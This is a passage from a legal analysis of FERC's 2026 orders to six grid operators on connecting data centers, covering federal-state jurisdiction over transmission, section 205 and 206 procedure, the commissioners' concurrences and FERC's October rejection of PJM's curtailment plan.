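In the third passage, FERC extended its December 2025 reasoning about co-located generators to those that serve an "electrically proximate" large load. The generator and the load must be close enough that they affect the wider grid as if they shared a substation. FERC's example is a separation of no more than two substations.

FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff should offer a connection process suited to these plants. For example, a plant might agree to match its output to the load's hourly forecast. PJM could then study mainly the local effects and might find that the grid needs fewer upgrades. FERC also suggested letting a new plant and a new data center share an existing plant's connection if their combined output stayed within the existing limit. A third option was a service for a new plant and a large co-located load that together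 send nothing to the grid.

FERC's claim of authority over generator connections is the best supported of its three jurisdictional claims. It rests on Order No. 2003 and the court decision upholding that rule, and FERC would be regulating the generator rather than the retail customer. FERC acknowledged that states have exclusive authority over resource planning and the generation mix. A faster connection might make a gas turbine beside a data center more attractive, but the state could still refuse to permit the turbine. Connecting the plant also would not include the right to use transmission, so an eligible customer would still have to arrange transmission service for the data center.

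### Where the orders come closest to retail regulation

FERC's theory covers many data centers on bundled service, even though FERC did not claim authority over bundled retail transmission as such. FERC noted that PJM's tariff requires a transmission owner to designate its retail loads just as any eligible customer must. The utility therefore has obligations as a transmission customer even when a data center it serves pays one combined retail price.

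A utility or state might object that a company using its own lines to supply its own retail customers is not buying transmission. The Supreme Court left that question open in 2002. The objection is weaker where a grid operator runs the lines and the utility takes service under the operator's tariff. FERC's theory might therefore be harder to defend in places such as Georgia, which has no grid operator.

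The operating requirements raise a more difficult problem. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff does not require transmission customers to let PJM disconnect large loads remotely when reliability is at risk. It also pointed to the lack of ramp limits, which restrict how quickly demand may change, and of rules for staying connected during brief disturbances. These duties would formally fall on the utility, which would also pay for the disconnection equipment. But the utility does not control how quickly a data center's computers start or stop drawing power, so it would almost certainly have to include the ramp limits in its retail contract with the data center.

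FERC can defend ramp limits as protection for the interstate system. PJM had warned that many large loads in one area could cause voltage and frequency fluctuations. A ramp limit also differs from the forced purchases that Justice Kagan used as an example in *EPSA*, because it lets the data center decide how much power to buy and does not set the retail price.

Remote disconnection is more intrusive because it interrupts retail service. If MISO or SPP adopted similar terms, a state might rely on *Northern States Power*, the Eighth Circuit's decision on curtailing bundled retail customers. The reason for disconnecting a customer would probably matter too. FERC's examples, emergencies and preventing harm to transmission equipment, are closely connected to its authority. Disconnecting a data center because the region has too few power plants would be harder to justify, since resource adequacy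 is largely a state responsibility. In June, FERC asked PJM only for a report on that subject.

The proposed study deadline of 60 to 90 days is easier to defend. It would bind PJM and the owners of the lines, but would not require them to build anything or begin service by a set date. The eligible customer would receive a report on the facilities needed, with a non-binding estimate of their cost and construction time. FERC took the range from comments on Wright's proposal, where several companies supported 60 days and others pointed to SPP's 90-day process.

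The deadline could still interfere with state regulation in two ways. First, the report would have to cover "Direct Assignment Facilities", which utilities build for a single customer's use. These might include a dedicated line to the data center, which a state could argue is local distribution. Second, a state might have its own timetable for a utility's studies of retail customers. FERC's deadline would run from when the operator or line owner received the request for transmission service, so the two timetables would conflict less if the utility finished the state process before making that request.

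FERC went beyond a preliminary finding on contracts between transmission owners and data centers. It found that companies should file these contracts with FERC if the data center guarantees payments toward the owner's federal revenue requirement, whether the parties sign voluntarily or because state law requires it. FERC did not itself require such contracts. The reference to state law was a significant addition because the earlier ComEd agreements had been voluntary.

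In a footnote, FERC emphasized that it did not intend to preempt or interfere with state measures to protect retail customers, including large load tariffs. The footnote does not settle the legal problem, because once a utility files a contract under section 205, FERC can review whether its terms are just and reasonable. If FERC rejected a term that the state had required, the state would have difficulty enforcing it.

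An ordinary retail tariff with a minimum monthly charge seems to fall outside the filing requirement, because the customer pays for retail service and does not guarantee the federal revenue requirement. A state that wants to keep control of its protections therefore has a reason to use a retail tariff. But the payments might not reduce transmission rates for other utilities' customers, as a group of wholesale transmission customers pointed out to FERC. FERC asked for further comments on whether a data center's direct agreement with the transmission owner could replace the proposed agreement with its utility. If so, a contract required by state law could also serve the federal purpose, but it would be subject to federal review.

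### Differences among the six orders

FERC made the same basic claim of exclusive jurisdiction over service to eligible customers in all six orders, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). In its order to ISO New England, FERC repeated its PJM reasoning on studies and cost shifting almost word for word.

The orders differ more in the reforms they cover. Baker Botts notes that the operators in the Midwest, California, New England and New York must respond on five areas of reform, including co-location, which FERC was handling separately for PJM. The Organization of MISO States' *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026) lists a section on co-location and load with its own generation, alongside sections on transmission studies and cost shifting. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load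 Interconnections* (2026) notes that FERC credited SPP and PJM for their earlier work on large loads.

The factual case for reform seems weakest in New England. ISO New England told FERC that it had not seen data center proposals on the scale of other regions, and it had only a couple of hundred megawatts of large loads in formal studies. FERC relied partly on growing interest in the region and the possibility of more requests. Since FERC has the burden of proof under section 206, a challenger could argue that a tariff is not unreasonable just because it lacks special rules for customers who have barely begun to arrive. FERC could answer that unclear rules are a defect even when they affect few customers, and that it is better to fix them before demand grows.

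FERC also has some useful precedent from New England, where it has accepted several agreements since 2021 in which transmission owners set terms for studying large load connections. FERC staff accepted these agreements through delegated orders, which carry less weight than a decision by the commissioners. But the filings show that some utilities treated these studies as a federal matter well before Wright's proposal.

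The definition of an eligible customer also varies. In PJM, a retail customer must be taking unbundled transmission service to qualify, while ISO New England's tariff also includes end users who are eligible to take it. More data centers in New England might therefore qualify as customers themselves, and FERC could then regulate their transmission service directly.

### What the five commissioners wrote about state authority

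All five commissioners supported the PJM order, and each wrote a concurrence. Judy Chang addressed Wright's theory most explicitly, writing that FERC "does not pursue the broad assertion of jurisdictional authority" in his proposal. She hoped this would ease the states' concerns and asked state regulators to tell FERC if they thought its preliminary findings still went too far.

Lindsay See treated state authority as a limit imposed by Congress. She quoted the declaration in section 201(a) that federal regulation extends only to matters the states do not regulate. Courts have given that language little force, but See used it to support a cautious approach. She thought FERC should clarify its own parts of the problem and help the states with theirs. She also asked the states what further information they needed to divide transmission costs among retail customers.

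Rosner wrote that the orders respect the boundary between federal and state authority that Congress drew and the Supreme Court has repeatedly affirmed. He recognized the states' exclusive authority to divide federal transmission charges among retail customers, including co-located loads, and noted that FERC depends on state permits for new power plants and transmission lines. Chairman Laura Swett listed respect for states' rights among the orders' aims, but she wrote mainly about FERC's choice of procedure and did not analyze the boundary.

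David LaCerte took a more aggressive position, writing that FERC had shown "considerable restraint in asserting the full scope of our jurisdiction" and that he was prepared to play "jurisdictional hardball" if necessary. He cited *New York v. FERC* as support for broad federal authority over transmission. He warned PJM that it would have to accept FERC's solutions if it failed to offer adequate ones, but a broader federal claim would also reduce the states' authority.

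LaCerte did not say whether FERC's unused authority includes the physical connection of a retail customer. But he described the narrow scope of the orders as a choice that FERC could revisit, while See emphasized the limits that the Federal Power Act places on FERC. Because FERC left the question open in the order, a future majority could adopt either view without overruling the order.

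## Why FERC issued six orders instead of a national rule

Many observers expected FERC to answer Wright's proposal with a national rule containing standard tariff language. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) called the six separate orders a significant departure from FERC's past reliance on broad rulemakings. The choice affects what FERC must prove and when anyone can challenge it in court, and it left much of the country outside the orders.

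### What FERC must find under section 206

FERC can investigate a tariff under section 206 in response to a complaint or, as it did in June, on its own motion. Either way, it must find the existing tariff unlawful before setting a replacement, and it must show that the replacement is just and reasonable.

Courts enforce this sequence strictly. In *Emera Maine v. FERC* (2017), the D.C. Circuit vacated FERC's decision to cut the base return on equity for New England's transmission owners from 11.14% to 10.57%. FERC had neither shown that the old figure was unlawful nor adequately justified the new one. Because more than one rate can be reasonable at the same time, a better rate does not prove that the existing one is unlawful. By the same reasoning, FERC cannot find the study procedures in PJM's tariff unlawful just by describing better ones.

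FERC made neither finding in the June orders. It wrote only that PJM's tariff "appears to be" unjust and unreasonable. The burden of proof stays with FERC, although the phrase "show cause" suggests that PJM must prove its tariff is lawful. If PJM had simply defended its tariff, FERC would have had to explain in a final order why the defense failed.

FERC also let PJM propose changes that would fix the tariff if FERC found it unlawful. PJM could therefore suggest a remedy without conceding that one was needed, and FERC could collect evidence at the same time on whether the tariff was unlawful and how to fix it.

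The order to PJM also set a refund effective date, the earliest date from which FERC can order refunds if it later finds a rate unlawful. The Federal Power Act allowed any date from the publication of FERC's notice to five months later, and FERC chose the earliest, as it usually does. The date probably matters little here. FERC mainly objects that the tariff lacks certain procedures, and it wants the reforms to apply prospectively, so it is hard to see what anyone would refund.

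### Why FERC wanted the operators to file first

Under section 205, a utility or grid operator voluntarily proposes a change to its own tariff. It must show that the new terms are just and reasonable, but FERC does not have to make the first finding, that the old terms were unlawful. The process can also be quick, because the Act generally requires 60 days' notice before a new rate takes effect, and FERC usually tries to rule within that time.

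The operators also stood to gain from drafting the proposals themselves. LaCerte told PJM that it would have the "benefits of first wielder of the pen". He cited *Oxy USA v. FERC* (1995), in which the D.C. Circuit said that a proposal "need not be the only reasonable methodology, or even the most accurate", and *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC* (2017), which prevents FERC from turning a utility's proposal into a completely different one. FERC gave up some control by inviting these filings, since it might have to accept terms it would not have written.

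FERC noted that PJM had not responded to earlier invitations to file, and LaCerte threatened to impose FERC's own solutions if PJM did not file this time. But FERC could impose them only by returning to section 206 and proving that the existing tariff was unlawful.

The right to file is also divided. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that they have exclusive rights over regional rates and rate design, including some provisions on cost allocation. FERC once tried to make them give up their right to file changes in rate design, but the D.C. Circuit stopped it in *Atlantic City Electric v. FERC* (2002). The owners therefore planned to file the cost recovery agreements and the rates for new services, while PJM worked on the application and study processes. This division helps explain why FERC addressed the June order to both PJM and the owners.

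### The timetable

Day Pitney's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to Six RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Integration* (2026) converted FERC's deadlines into calendar dates, moving two of them from a weekend to the following Monday:

| Time allowed | Date in 2026 | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | July 9 | Requests to intervene in the case |
| 30 days | July 20 | The operator's report on having enough generation |
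| 45 days | August 3 | Requests to pause all or part of the case |
| 60 days | August 17 | A defense of the tariff, or an explanation of what would fix it |
| 30 days after the responses | September 16, if the responses arrived on the last day | Replies from everyone else |

The first deadline mattered because intervening makes a person or organization a party, and only a party can later ask for rehearing and go to court.

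FERC said it would grant an abeyance, or pause, for at most 90 days after the response deadline. An applicant had to describe the section 205 filing it planned and say when it would submit it. FERC said it would look "with great disfavor" on requests for more time. The limit was fairly tight because operators usually develop tariff changes in meetings with utilities, customers and other interested companies. The National Law Review noted that this can take several months or longer.

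PJM, a group of its transmission owners and a smaller owner called Silver Run all asked for the full 90 days. On August 14, FERC (2026) agreed, moving the deadline for responses to November 16 and the deadline for replies to December 16. It also said that if a company addressed the preliminary findings in a section 205 filing by November 16, the company would not have to respond to the June order for now, and the section 206 case would stay on hold until FERC decided otherwise. PJM could therefore avoid defending its old tariff by making such a filing, provided FERC did not revive the case.

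The other operators received similar extensions, to November 20 for SPP and November 16 for the rest, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors. The extensions lengthened the 60-day deadline to five months, but Gayed reported that by November 19 all six operators had filed proposals under section 205, the procedure FERC preferred.

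### Chairman Swett's reasons

Swett wrote that separate orders would suit regional differences better than a single rule. California's grid operator, for example, does not offer the traditional transmission services that Order No. 888 created, so FERC had to analyze its tariff differently. Data center capacity in MISO has grown by 43% a year since 2020, according to Day Pitney, while New England has seen little of this growth. According to White & Case, transmission owners in some regions study new loads under one-off agreements, while other regions have formal processes that take about nine months.

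A national rule could have allowed for such differences, and FERC has let grid operators depart from its standard terms before. But Swett said that working out the variations would have added steps to an already slow process.

Her second reason was speed. A rulemaking needs a proposed rule, public comments, a final rule and usually rehearing. Utilities then file tariff changes to comply, often several times. For Order No. 2023, which reformed the process for connecting power plants, FERC issued an advance notice in July 2021 and was still dealing with compliance in June 2026. In November 2016, FERC proposed what became Order No. 2222, which lets groups of small energy resources into wholesale markets. Compliance arguably ended in May 2026, though some operators had still not put all their new rules into effect.

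Swett said she did not mean that a rule on large loads would take as long. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimated that drafting and finalizing one would take two to five years.

Show cause cases can be slow too. The PJM co-location case took ten months to reach a final finding, and PJM proposed to start the new services only in June 2029. A show cause case probably produces a decision sooner than a rulemaking would, but it is less certain that data centers can use the new service sooner.

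Swett relied on *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) for FERC's freedom to choose between the two procedures. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let managers of a utility holding company benefit from shares they bought during its reorganization, although no general rule prohibited the purchases. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, saying that the choice between a general rule and individual cases "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency."

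A challenger who argues only that FERC should have written a rule would therefore probably lose. But *Chenery* does not expand an agency's jurisdiction or reduce what FERC must prove under section 206. It also requires a court to judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave. If FERC's narrow theory of jurisdiction failed in court, its lawyers could not save the order by switching to Wright's broader one.

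### What FERC gave up

Chang pointed out that using section 206 restricts private discussion of the issues between commissioners and interested outsiders, including state regulators. FERC's ex parte rules apply because the proceedings are contested cases about particular companies' tariffs. A rulemaking would have left more room for informal conversations.

This is a loss, because state commissions know a great deal about how local utilities study retail customers, and several FERC commissioners had stressed cooperation with them. State regulators can still put their views in formal filings, as Day Pitney advised. The joint hearings OPSI suggested would also keep the discussion on the public record.

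Separate cases are also harder to follow. White & Case warned that six simultaneous proceedings might limit meaningful participation and make it hard for parties to preserve their rights. Illinois lies partly in PJM and partly in MISO, so its commission had to follow two dockets rather than the one that a national rule would have required. A small consumer office or a developer with projects in several regions might have to follow more.

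Another risk is that a developer could face different deposits, deadlines and definitions on either side of a boundary between two operators. Swett cited *Central Hudson v. FERC* (2025), in which the D.C. Circuit recognized that FERC has long let operators follow different rules because of regional variations. That decision should protect differences that have a regional explanation, but it would help less if FERC approved a strict payment guarantee in one region and a weak one in another without giving a reason.

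### Is this route more "legally durable"?

Swett described the orders as "legally durable", and American Action Forum argued that targeted orders within FERC's jurisdiction give it the most protection against state challenges. That argument combines the decision about how much authority to claim with the decision to issue orders instead of a rule. FERC avoided much of the dispute with the states by not claiming authority over the retail connection. It could have written a national rule on the same narrow theory, so the case for six orders has to rest on the advantages of proceeding by order.

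Issuing six orders instead of a national rule may make it harder for FERC to support its findings with evidence. Swett cited *Interstate Natural Gas Association v. FERC* (2002), which lets FERC rely on general findings of a systemic problem to support an industry-wide solution. That precedent would have helped FERC defend a national rule. Under section 206, however, FERC must show that a particular tariff is unlawful, and in June it relied heavily on comments about Wright's national proposal. White & Case considers it an "open question" whether that record can sustain a final finding.

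The comments were probably enough to open the cases, since FERC had not yet decided anything. They might also support part of a final finding. Many concerned PJM specifically, and FERC can prove that a tariff lacks a study process by reading it. FERC would still need to show that the omission makes transmission rates or practices unjust in that region. This should be easier in MISO, which acknowledged that its tariff does not "provide a consistent or transparent framework to evaluate" large loads. National comments are a much weaker substitute for local evidence in New England, where few such loads have appeared.

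Chang seemed aware of the problem. She wrote that FERC could not make reasoned decisions without accurately understanding each region's existing processes, and she urged interested parties to supply the evidence. FERC can add their filings to the record before it makes a final finding. If FERC accepts a section 205 proposal instead, it won't need that finding, which is probably the greatest legal advantage of the route it chose.

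The procedure also delays court review. In *Federal Power Commission v. Metropolitan Edison* (1938), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Power Act lets courts review definitive orders on the merits, not preliminary or procedural ones. The June orders required the operators to respond but did not change their tariffs, so a court would probably dismiss most challenges as premature. Some parties asked FERC to rehear the PJM order, but a rehearing request does not by itself make a preliminary order reviewable.

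One part of the order might be an exception, because FERC went beyond a preliminary finding when it said that companies should file certain payment agreements between transmission owners and data centers. A company that had to file such an agreement could argue that FERC had already decided its obligations. FERC's general statements about its jurisdiction seem less suitable for immediate review because they do not yet require anyone to do anything.

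Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that the orders protect FERC "for now" from litigation over its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). That protection will weaken once FERC accepts an operator's proposal or imposes a replacement tariff. A state that objects must first seek rehearing within 30 days, and can then ask a federal appeals court to decide whether the new terms regulate retail service. The court would decide that question for itself, even if the operator had proposed the terms voluntarily.

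Six tariffs could also lead to six lawsuits in different courts. The Act lets a challenger go to the D.C. Circuit or to the appeals court for the region where the utility is located or has its principal place of business. A state unhappy with SPP's tariff might choose the Eighth Circuit because of *Northern States Power*, while someone challenging PJM's could go elsewhere. Challenges to a single national rule would normally go to one court. Separate orders therefore make conflicting rulings more likely, but they also limit what FERC loses in any one defeat. If a court rejected PJM's remote disconnection terms, for example, the other five tariffs would remain in force, though they could be challenged too.

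### The regions without a grid operator

Swett wrote that the six markets cover nearly two-thirds of the load served under FERC-regulated rates, and called them a prudent place to start. The orders leave out the rest, including load in Georgia and much of Duke Energy's territory. According to Steptoe's *Accelerating grid access for large loads*, transmission providers in the excluded areas do not have to consider any reforms for now. Swett and Rosner encouraged these providers to propose changes voluntarily, but the providers face no deadline and no preliminary finding against their tariffs.

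This omission lets FERC put off the unsettled question of bundled retail transmission, which is harder to avoid where a utility uses its own lines and takes no service from a grid operator.

FERC kept the docket for Wright's proposal open, and Swett said FERC might use it for utilities outside the six regions. Foley & Lardner thinks FERC could return to a broader rule if the regional approach falls short of its goals. FERC would normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. That would give utilities in the Southeast and much of the West ample warning, but data centers there would wait longer for any federal standard.

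## FERC's October 2026 rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

In its June orders, FERC asked grid operators to report on the problem of data centers that are ready to connect when the region lacks the generation to serve them, but it did not decide what should happen in that case. PJM proposed connecting these data centers anyway and cutting their power first in a shortage. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of that plan, partly because the plan appeared to regulate retail customers. No court had forced FERC to set this limit, so the ruling is the clearest evidence so far of where FERC itself thinks federal rules for data centers must stop.

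### The market monitor's complaint

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, had proposed a stricter solution in a complaint filed in November 2025. The monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has enough transmission and generating capacity to serve them reliably, and it wanted PJM to put that rule in its tariff. It favored making data centers wait in a queue for that capacity, but PJM's board preferred to let them connect and accept possible cuts.

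FERC unanimously denied the monitor's complaint on March 23, 2026, according to *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, a summary from New York's reliability council, NYSRC. The monitor had the burden of proof under section 206 and had not shown that PJM's tariff was unlawful or that PJM was violating any requirement. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that one of FERC's reasons was that national reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but do not require it to fix the shortfall.

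The March order is a weak precedent on jurisdiction. FERC did not decide that PJM could never refuse a large load, and it wrote that its rejection was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues". But under FERC's reading, PJM can report a shortage every year without violating the reliability standards.

State officials disagreed about how much to leave to the states. New Jersey's utility regulator argued that state oversight of these connections would be insufficient because one large load can affect costs and reliability across the region. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM had no way to moderate demand growth, but he opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM to bring new power plants online faster and encourage data centers to accept curtailment. Consumer advocates from five states supported the monitor and thought PJM approved utilities' requests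 with little scrutiny. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club objected that the monitor's remedy was vague and would intrude on state jurisdiction.

### What PJM proposed

Each of PJM's capacity auctions covers a year beginning June 1. The 2027/28 auction fell 6,623 MW short of what PJM needed for reliability, and the 2028/29 auction fell 6,831 MW short, or nearly 5%. Both cleared at the maximum price PJM allows, so the price could not rise further to attract more supply.

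In July, PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026), which the June order had required, described the ideas then under discussion. On August 13, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a plan called Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

PJM's plan applied to large loads that entered service after June 1, 2027, including expansions that took a smaller site over the 50 MW threshold FERC had suggested in June. It counted affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius as one site. A data center could avoid curtailment if it brought enough new capacity to cover its demand, or if PJM assigned it capacity from the Reliability Backstop Procurement, a separate emergency purchase of new supply. The plan did not apply to areas where utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction.

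PJM could order a cut only after the capacity auction for that year had fallen short because of new large loads without new capacity. It also had to expect too little supply to maintain its reserves or keep the system within the limits that prevent cascading outages. The cut would come early in PJM's emergency sequence. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would reduce the uncovered load before calling on its existing pre-emergency demand response, the customers it already pays to use less.

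Under the proposal, PJM would tell each local utility how much demand to cut, up to the amount of new large-load demand in its area not covered by new capacity. If a utility had 1,000 MW of new data centers with 600 MW of new capacity among them, PJM could order a cut of up to 400 MW. The utility would have to comply, but it would choose which customers to cut under a state-approved plan. A data center with backup generators could switch to them and keep running.

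The plan also offered credits for these reductions. States and utilities would decide how to divide the associated retail costs among customers, according to PJM's fact sheet *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026).

Under the "bring your own new capacity" rules, PJM would measure new supply as unforced capacity, which discounts a plant's rated output for the times it is likely to be unavailable. The developer would have to report its arrangement with the plant to PJM, and the arrangement would protect the data center from curtailment only after the plant had cleared a capacity auction.

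PJM also wanted to leave uncovered new large loads out of the auction's demand curve, beginning with the 2029/30 delivery year. The curve determines how much capacity PJM tries to buy, so this change would keep data centers that had brought no supply from raising capacity prices for other customers.

### How PJM defended its authority

PJM told FERC that the plan fell "squarely" within federal authority over transmission and wholesale sales. It described curtailment as a condition on taking transmission service and the division of work with the states as "cooperative federalism". The federal tariff would set the amount of the reduction in each area, while states would keep control of retail costs and local plans for cutting power. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* likewise described a plan in which states and utilities would decide how to apply the cuts to individual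 retail customers.

PJM said it had developed the proposal in consultation with the states, and it offered to help them write model retail tariffs. Virginia's commission had already announced workshops on the subject. To support the change to the auction, PJM cited a January 2026 statement by the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and 13 governors. That does not show that the governors supported the order in which PJM proposed to cut off customers.

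PJM relied on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026, for the principle that data centers should supply their own power. Companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need. The pledge supports PJM's claim that its terms were practical, but a voluntary promise cannot give FERC jurisdiction.

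PJM's best precedent was SPP's conditional service for large loads. SPP can interrupt that service until the customer has enough generation, the network upgrades are complete, or both. PJM thought its plan followed the same principle.

PJM also expected the objection that it was treating new data centers unfairly. It argued that they were a separate class because they were causing the shortage by arriving without new supply, and that each of them could avoid curtailment by bringing capacity.

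### What FERC accepted and rejected

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads, but rejected the interim service and the capacity rules. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC rejected them because parts of the plan seemed to exceed its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that other parts were reasonable and free of undue discrimination. The summary mentions a concurrence by Commissioner David Rosner and no dissent.

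On jurisdiction, FERC was concerned that several provisions of PJM's plan "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", according to the investment newsletter article *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). FERC noted that these loads are mostly retail customers and objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

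PJM had told FERC that states and utilities would make that choice. FERC's description still seems fair, because the plan left them little practical room to choose anyone but the data centers. In the example above, the utility has to cut 400 MW because its data centers lack that much new capacity. If the state protected the data centers, the utility would have to cut households or factories instead, before PJM had called on customers who are paid to reduce their use. PJM also told the public in a fact sheet that "certain new Large Loads would be curtailed before other customers."

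The word "appear" makes the ruling less definite. PJM had filed under section 205, so it had to justify its proposal, and FERC could reject the plan without defining the exact limit of federal power. A later commission would have some room to treat a better-drafted plan differently. Gayed notes that PJM may file again, and Tri-State had already won approval for large-load terms after FERC rejected its first attempt.

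FERC thought the plan might be discriminatory, a separate obstacle from its possible intrusion on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The cutoff date is one likely weakness on discrimination. If two identical data centers opened in May and July of 2027, neither with new capacity, only the second could be curtailed under the plan. PJM could answer that any new rule needs a starting date, but both data centers would add to the same shortage.

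Better evidence might help PJM overcome one of the two grounds by showing that a difference in treatment is justified, but it cannot bring a retail matter under federal jurisdiction. The change to the capacity auction seems the easiest part to defend as federal because it concerns how much PJM buys in a wholesale market. But PJM acknowledged that this change depended on the capacity rules, so it would be hard to keep without them.

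FERC accepted the registry, effective October 12. PJM had proposed to record each load's size, location, start date and backup generation, and to share the information with states and utilities, subject to confidentiality rules. PJM's proposed definition has no minimum voltage, unlike the one FERC suggested in June, so the registry can include a large customer on a local distribution line. The registry intrudes much less on state authority than curtailment would, because it collects facts that PJM needs to forecast demand and does not change retail service.

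### Remote disconnection and curtailment compared

In June, FERC suggested that PJM's tariff should require equipment for disconnecting large loads remotely when reliability is at risk. A data center could lose power on PJM's instruction under that requirement too, so it is not obvious why the requirement should be acceptable when the curtailment plan was not. The passages Gayed quotes do not mention remote disconnection, so they only imply an answer. A comparison with other interruptible services helps to test it.

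| Arrangement | Who takes on the federal duty | When power may be cut | FERC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim network service for co-located load | An eligible customer that requests the service | Until network upgrades are complete | Required in December 2025 |
| SPP's conditional service | A transmission customer serving the large load | Until enough generation or upgrades are in place | Accepted in June 2026 |
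| Remote disconnection in PJM | The transmission customer serving the large load | When reliability is at risk | Suggested in June 2026, with only preliminary findings |
| PJM's interim resource adequacy service | Utilities, according to PJM; apparently the large loads themselves, according to FERC | In a supply emergency, if the load lacks new capacity | Rejected in October 2026 |

If PJM adopted the remote disconnection requirement, a state could cite the October order against it.

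One difference is who has the legal duty. FERC's December 2025 order made an eligible customer responsible for each co-located load's transmission, as Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* notes, and the June order took the same approach. PJM tried something similar by requiring the data center's supplier to bring new capacity or face cuts, but FERC thought that some provisions appeared to bind the data centers directly. If this were the only problem, PJM could probably solve it by redrafting those provisions.

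The objection to choosing among retail customers is harder to avoid. PJM's plan would have cut power to new data centers without capacity before anyone else. A requirement to install a switch does not set that order or determine when PJM uses the switch, but the difference may be small in practice. If only large loads have remote switches, PJM will be tempted to use those first, and the tariff will have influenced which retail customers lose power.

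The SPP service casts doubt on the idea that FERC objected because PJM was responding to a shortage of generation, which is largely a state responsibility. Under that service, SPP may also interrupt a customer that lacks enough generation.

Whether customers consent to curtailment seems more important. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that customers taking interim network service agree to be curtailed before a system emergency and pay no charge for generating capacity. Economically, this is close to what PJM proposed in August. But a transmission customer has to request the interim service, usually to get a data center connected sooner, whereas PJM's plan would have made curtailment the default for every new large load without its own capacity.

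PJM could reply that bringing capacity was also a choice. That argument is somewhat persuasive, especially when applied to a company that has signed the pledge. It is weaker when applied to a developer that cannot get a new plant through a capacity auction before its data center opens.

These decisions are consistent if FERC may let a utility buy interruptible transmission for a data center, and may require equipment to enforce the interruption, but may not impose interruption on a class of retail customers who did not ask for it. This distinction is inferred from the outcomes, and it would be hard to apply if PJM required remote disconnection equipment for all large loads and then wrote rules for using it during capacity shortages.

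### Who is responsible for having enough power

The October order left some federal control over resource adequacy. On September 29, FERC had accepted PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement but suspended it for five months. It ordered a hearing on who would pay, when transmission owners could withdraw, and what financial security suppliers of retail customers must provide. Gayed reports that FERC approved the core design, including an average price cap of $555 per megawatt per day, compared with $325 in the latest regular auction.

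FERC has a strong claim to authority over the backstop because PJM would be buying capacity at wholesale. FERC can also regulate how PJM divides the cost among the companies that supply retail customers. State commissions then decide which retail customers pay. Authority is split the same way in a shortage. PJM can tell a utility how much load to cut to protect the grid, but the state has the stronger claim to decide which customers lose power.

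This division does not resolve New Jersey's concern about effects across state lines. If one state lets data centers connect without new generation and then protects them from cuts, PJM may have to find the missing power elsewhere in the region. PJM's plan would have directed cuts to the areas where the uncovered data centers were. Faster studies of new power plants might reduce the shortage, though they don't guarantee that anyone will build the plants. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed in November to study plants and large loads together in a one-year review.

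SEJ's news digest *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) described the October ruling as leaving the issue largely to the states. A state could make early curtailment a condition of retail service for data centers without new capacity and use PJM's registry to identify them. PJM had hoped to encourage such rules. But regulators in 13 states and the District of Columbia would each have to adopt them to cover the whole region, and a state competing for data centers might prefer not to.

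## How states, utilities and grid operators responded to the June orders

State regulators responded fairly warmly to the June orders. The six cases FERC opened that month were still on hold in October, when it rejected PJM's curtailment plan, because the operators were writing new rules. In November, no operator chose to defend its old tariff. The harder disagreements are likely to be over the new terms the operators proposed, because several of them come close to governing retail service.

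### Public statements

NARUC (2026) responded on the day FERC issued the orders. Its president, Washington State utility regulator Ann Rendahl, thanked FERC's commissioners for "recognizing the critical role of states and state regulators". She also welcomed their interest in making transmission rates more transparent, since retail customers end up paying them. NARUC had been much more hostile to Wright's proposal.

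But Rendahl was reacting to what the commissioners said at their meeting, because FERC had not yet posted the orders. She promised more substantive comments once NARUC's members had analyzed the orders. Her statement is therefore weak evidence that the states accept FERC's claim of exclusive authority over transmission studies. She also mentioned "much good work already taking place at the state level", presumably including the large load tariffs that NARUC had described to FERC in April, but she did not name a state law or tariff that the orders might threaten.

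Others praised FERC's decision to issue separate orders. Mark Christie, a former Republican chairman of FERC, preferred them to what he called a "very flawed regulation", Bloomberg Law reported. Larry Gasteiger, a former FERC official, thought they made "a lot of sense" because they avoided the delays of a long rulemaking. Power for Tomorrow argued that the six markets differ too much for a single docket, and expected the orders to put PJM "in the spotlight" because its last capacity auction had fallen so far short. The group had less reason than most to object, because the orders left out many of the traditional, plant-owning utilities it defends.

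This praise does not settle who has jurisdiction, because a state can prefer six regional cases to a national rule and still think that a particular tariff term regulates its retail customers.

### Interventions, rehearing requests and the courts

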